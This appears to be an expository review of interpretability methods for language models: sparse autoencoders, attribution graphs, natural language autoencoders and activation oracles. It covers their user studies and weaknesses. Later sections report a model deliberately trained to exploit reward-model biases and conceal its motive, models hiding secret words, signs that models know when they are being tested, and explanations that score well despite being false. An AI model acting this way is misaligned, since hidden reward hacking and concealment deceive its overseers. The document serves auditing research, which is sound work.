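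On Gemma-2-2B, the scores peaked for SAEs with between 20 and 100 active features per token. This fits the argument that an SAE can be too sparse, and the evidence is task performance rather than a count of bits. The best range probably depends on the task, though, because the best level of sparsity was quite different on a second test, which measured whether removing one class's features left other classes unaffected.

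### Five researchers explore a news classifier

In SHIFT, the reader gets a ranked list of features and makes a yes-or-no decision about each. Kerrigan and colleagues studied a more open-ended task with SAEfarer, a tool for exploring the SAE features of a text classifier. The classifier sorted news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Its SAE had 6,144 features, with exactly 8 active for each token.

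Because 6,144 features are too many to read in one sitting, SAEfarer ranks them by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and errors. For example, a user can find the features whose articles the classifier most often labels "business" when the correct label is "science and technology". The page for each feature shows the passages that activate it most, the classifier's results on those articles, and a box for testing new text.

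The five participants were PhD students who did research related to interpretable machine learning and already knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice, each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good" on the standard scale.

Even these experts had trouble decoding some features. SAEfarer showed only a few words around each active token, and the experts often wanted to read the whole article. Without it, they sometimes couldn't tell what a feature represented, or whether the classifier or the article's label was wrong. Interpretations were also hard to check, because copying a passage into the test box didn't always reproduce the feature's activation, which can depend on words outside the passage.

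Other features had no clear meaning. One participant called SAEfarer "a nice tool, for sure", but thought the quality of the SAEs would limit it. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest experimenting more with the SAE's size and sparsity could help.

Participants also wanted to view several features together, such as all the features active in one article or groups that tended to occur with the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that a person should be able to understand each feature separately, because 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs. Understanding features separately makes decoding manageable, but the participants' requests suggest that people still need a way to combine features after decoding them.

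The study didn't test whether participants' conclusions about the classifier were correct, or compare SAEfarer with another tool. SAEfarer's rankings show only that a feature tends to occur with a prediction or an error, whereas SHIFT estimates the effect of removing the feature. A SAEfarer user could therefore spend time interpreting a top-ranked feature that has no effect on the classifier.

### From one feature to five, with a simulated judge

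Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, varied how many SAE features a judge saw. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, prompted to simulate human decisions. They trained two other language models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. The judge saw an input and its one to five most important SAE features, and had to say whether the model being judged had trained on toxic comments.

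The researchers first calculated the accuracy of an ideal judge who knows exactly how often each explanation occurs with each kind of model. This accuracy is an upper limit for anyone who sees the same explanation. It rose as the list grew from one feature to three, then levelled off. With three features, the features alone provided about 96% of the improvement available from the full input.

Compared with showing Qwen no features, showing it one or two made no difference to its accuracy on average, but three raised it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. The fourth and fifth features would have given an ideal judge almost no new information, but they seem to have helped Qwen use information it already had. Perhaps a second feature on the same theme makes a pattern easier to notice. Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen was missing much of the available information and suggest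 that training could help judges use it better.

It is unknown whether people would also benefit from the extra features. Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as its effect on human decision-makers, but this experiment measured the gains of 2 to 4 points on Qwen and included no humans.

Tests with a language model can show that a list contains information some reader could use, and they let researchers compare many list lengths cheaply before recruiting anyone. They don't measure how long people would take, or whether people would get tired or overlook items, as they did when searching photographs for 32 concepts instead of 8. A person might need another minute or two to decode two more features, while a language model needs very little extra computation. The model's judgements can also differ from people's, as the modest agreement between Claude and the researchers'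 labels suggests. Giving the same lists to people and timing them would show whether a fourth and fifth feature are worth reading.

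## Written explanations in place of feature lists

Even a short list of SAE features needed trained people to sort it. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs as objects that "trained researchers need to carefully interpret". It introduces a method that writes an explanation in English instead. The method applies to language models in general, not classifiers, so there is no fixed set of labels, and the explanation describes the model's internal state partway through a text.

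An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to which others, and eventually to the output, for a single prompt. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe one from earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph's main path runs from "Dallas" to a feature for Texas, and then to the answer, "Austin".

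Reading even this small graph takes several steps. Someone first has to work out what the features mean, such as that one means "Texas". The reader then follows the links and judges which paths matter. The result is still a hypothesis, partly because the graph describes a replacement network that imitates Claude but has more readable parts. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld note that making such a graph takes a great deal of human effort for every prompt.

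### Adding prose to the graph

One way to help the reader is to keep the graph and add a written explanation. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application that does this for a language model with seven billion parameters. The first page has heatmaps of how much each input word influenced each output word. The second places the prompt on a map of task types, such as translating or naming capitals, and the third shows a circuit graph, a kind of attribution graph. Another model, which can read images, is given each chart and a summary of its data, and explains the chart in prose.

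Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Students who were novices with language models scored 0.95 on average, intermediate users 0.98 and experts 1.00. Experience did not correlate significantly with score (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), and Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to understanding.

That conclusion needs more evidence. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.67, so experience could still matter a lot. Almost everyone answered almost everything correctly, which suggests the questions were too easy to separate the groups. Eidt and Feldhus report no comparison group without the written explanations. In interviews, participants said the main circuit graph showed too much at once, and they often relied on the facilitator for context.

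ELIA also checks its written explanations by splitting them into claims and comparing each with the data behind the chart. It verified 297 of 308 claims about circuits (96%) and 181 of 204 about heatmaps (89%). However, the model that wrote the explanation also checks its general claims. In one example, it accepted a statement about what early layers do because this was "a well-established general principle", which doesn't show that the layers did it on that prompt.

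### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains activations in written text, without using the graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from three copies of the same language model. The first copy, the target, processes some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ for one token at one layer.

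The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with $h$ inserted where one token would normally go. It writes an explanation $z$, made up of four or five short passages. The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads $z$, without seeing the original text or activation, and outputs its own estimate of the activation, $\text{AR}(z)$. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

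$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to a smaller reconstruction error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

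$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

If the average guess has an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was asked to describe what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about". During reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting from this starting point helps keep the explanations readable.

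A written explanation is much easier to understand than a feature number. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation for the line break at the end repeatedly mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit", before Claude had written anything. It also included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

To test whether Claude's activation represented a planned rhyme, the researchers changed the explanation's references to rabbits into references to mice and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". The procedure worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting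 lines were odd.

### How false sentences can reconstruct well

The training reward compares two vectors and does not measure whether a sentence is true. If the verbalizer wrote "a baking recipe" for every text about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to turn those words into an activation for dogs, and the two would still score well.

A group of researchers tried something close to this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. One started from Claude's usual summaries and the other from statements that Claude had instructions to make false. Another Claude model then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were true of the text:

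| Starting summaries | FVE at the start | FVE after training | True claims at the start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning also made the first NLA less truthful while improving its score.

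A few correct words, rather than the false claims, may account for most of the FVE. Even when told to make everything up, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The larger NLA for Opus 4.6 made true claims more often. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were true, as were 28% of its claims about names and 24% of its claims about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than the small model's, so FVE is a poor guide to which NLA's claims to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated the method on three open models, the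 rate rose as reconstruction improved.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem goes beyond invented details. Their example is an explanation that identifies an activation by the words it responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news. This added claim is about what the activation does, which is usually what the reader wants to know.

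The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, deleting the second half would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, the verbalizer gets credit for moving the vector closer to the original, whether or not the statement is true. An experiment like the one with Texas and California could distinguish the true statement from the false one, because they imply different behaviour when someone changes the activation.

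This reasoning seems right, and earlier evidence supports it. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that an explanation was enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim whose content is false.

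Useless statements may be less common than the example suggests because they take up space. In another experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed that sentence completely within 100 steps, probably because explanations were limited to 150 tokens and other words helped more. So there is some pressure against statements that don't help the reconstruction, but no equivalent pressure against false statements that do.

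One piece of Šekrst and Geld's evidence is weaker than they suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction most, a related false claim less, and an unrelated false claim least. Šekrst and Geld say that a measure of truth would penalise all false claims equally, so the score must reflect closeness to the text. But a claim can be partly right. An NLA that names the wrong historical source for a text about Korean records still gets the subject right, and a graded measure of accuracy would put the claims in the same order. The stronger objection is that every claim in this test was about the text Claude had read, and none was about what Claude was doing with it.

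Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipate much of the criticism by treating NLA explanations as hypotheses and checking them with other methods. In one case, Claude ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and gave the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92".

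Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available where people most want to use NLAs, such as finding out whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. NLA explanations mentioned testing for 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figures also rose and fell as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed Claude's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model tracks the difference, but it could be a response to artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested. The same doubt applies to an SAE feature labelled "being tested", and to naming internal states in general. The problem may be worse for NLAs because they write a new explanation for every text, whereas an SAE feature stays the same across texts, so people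 can test its label repeatedly.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Given the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the models. The researchers knew each word, so they could check the explanations. But naming a secret word only requires identifying what the activation contains, so the result doesn't address Šekrst and Geld's objection about what an activation does.

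Their proposed remedy is to edit the part of the explanation that says what the activation does and check whether the reconstructor's output changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, the difference between the two reconstructions can be used to steer the model, as in the rabbit example, to test whether it behaves as the explanation predicts. This would be a much better check than the score alone, but the model might pass it simply by responding to the added vector as it would to a new instruction in the prompt.

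### Reading for themes

Anthropic advises reading NLA explanations for their themes and not relying on single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to a claim that appears in the explanations of several nearby tokens, because such claims were more often true.

Following this advice means more reading. An NLA produces about 500 tokens for each activation, or roughly 375 words, which take a little over a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute. Comparing the explanations of ten neighbouring tokens would take about 16 minutes, and reading one for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 26 hours. Running the NLA also takes a lot of compute, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

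The explanations are dense because they report a lot about each activation, though each sentence is easy to read. Shortening them loses information, as the FVE fell substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compressed them to two or three sentences. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made little difference. The small effect of paraphrasing suggests that the NLA doesn't rely on a hidden code in its choice of words.

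Language models can do some of the reading. To measure awareness of testing, the researchers had a language model grade explanations for 50 tokens from each transcript. Its grades agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand. This agreement shows that the grader interpreted the explanations correctly, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were true.

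It is unclear how long an explanation should be for a human reader. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that medium-length answers best helped people catch a language model's errors, but it tested the model's answers to users, not explanations of its internals. People can't compare a sentence about an activation with what they already know, as they can with an answer.

### Looking for a hidden motive

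Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find something a model conceals. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 things reward models supposedly favour. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide the reason.

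The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the target and use various tools. It succeeded if its report showed that the target knew it was exploiting reward-model biases, so finding the chocolate alone didn't count. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until the model's grades matched theirs on 22 reports.

Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In successful runs, the NLA typically described a habit as an instance of a known reward-model bias.

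This is a large relative improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. The auditors with NLAs also didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. When they could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA didn't help.

The researchers also had an advantage that an ordinary audit might lack. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the motive behind them.

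The test has a known answer, so it shows that some NLA statements about a model's motives are correct. It doesn't show that the verbalizer read the motive from the activation, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the target and had the same knowledge of the fictional study in its weights. Something in the activation may have prompted it to recall that knowledge. The distinction matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment.

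### Asking a question instead

A reader who already knows what to look for can ask about an activation directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about one or more activations in words, such as whether the text has a positive tone. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, covering three kinds of task: answering questions about the target model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations.

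An oracle is therefore trained on correct answers, whereas an NLA is trained on reconstruction. The oracle's training targets accuracy more directly, but only for the kinds of question that researchers know how to mark. It also takes less compute. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion parameters, while the reinforcement learning for an NLA on a 27-billion-parameter model took 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs).

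The oracles did well on some tasks they had not been trained on. An oracle found the secret word concealed by each of 20 models 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It scored 59% against 52% on models that followed a hidden instruction. Like the NLA audit, these tests used models with planted secrets.

A short answer takes far less time to read than 500 tokens, but the reader has to know what to ask. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask about that. The researchers later found faulty training data that explained the behavior.

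A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian might say yes because this sounds plausible, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an unprompted mention better evidence. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to ten percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low, because they never learned to express uncertainty.
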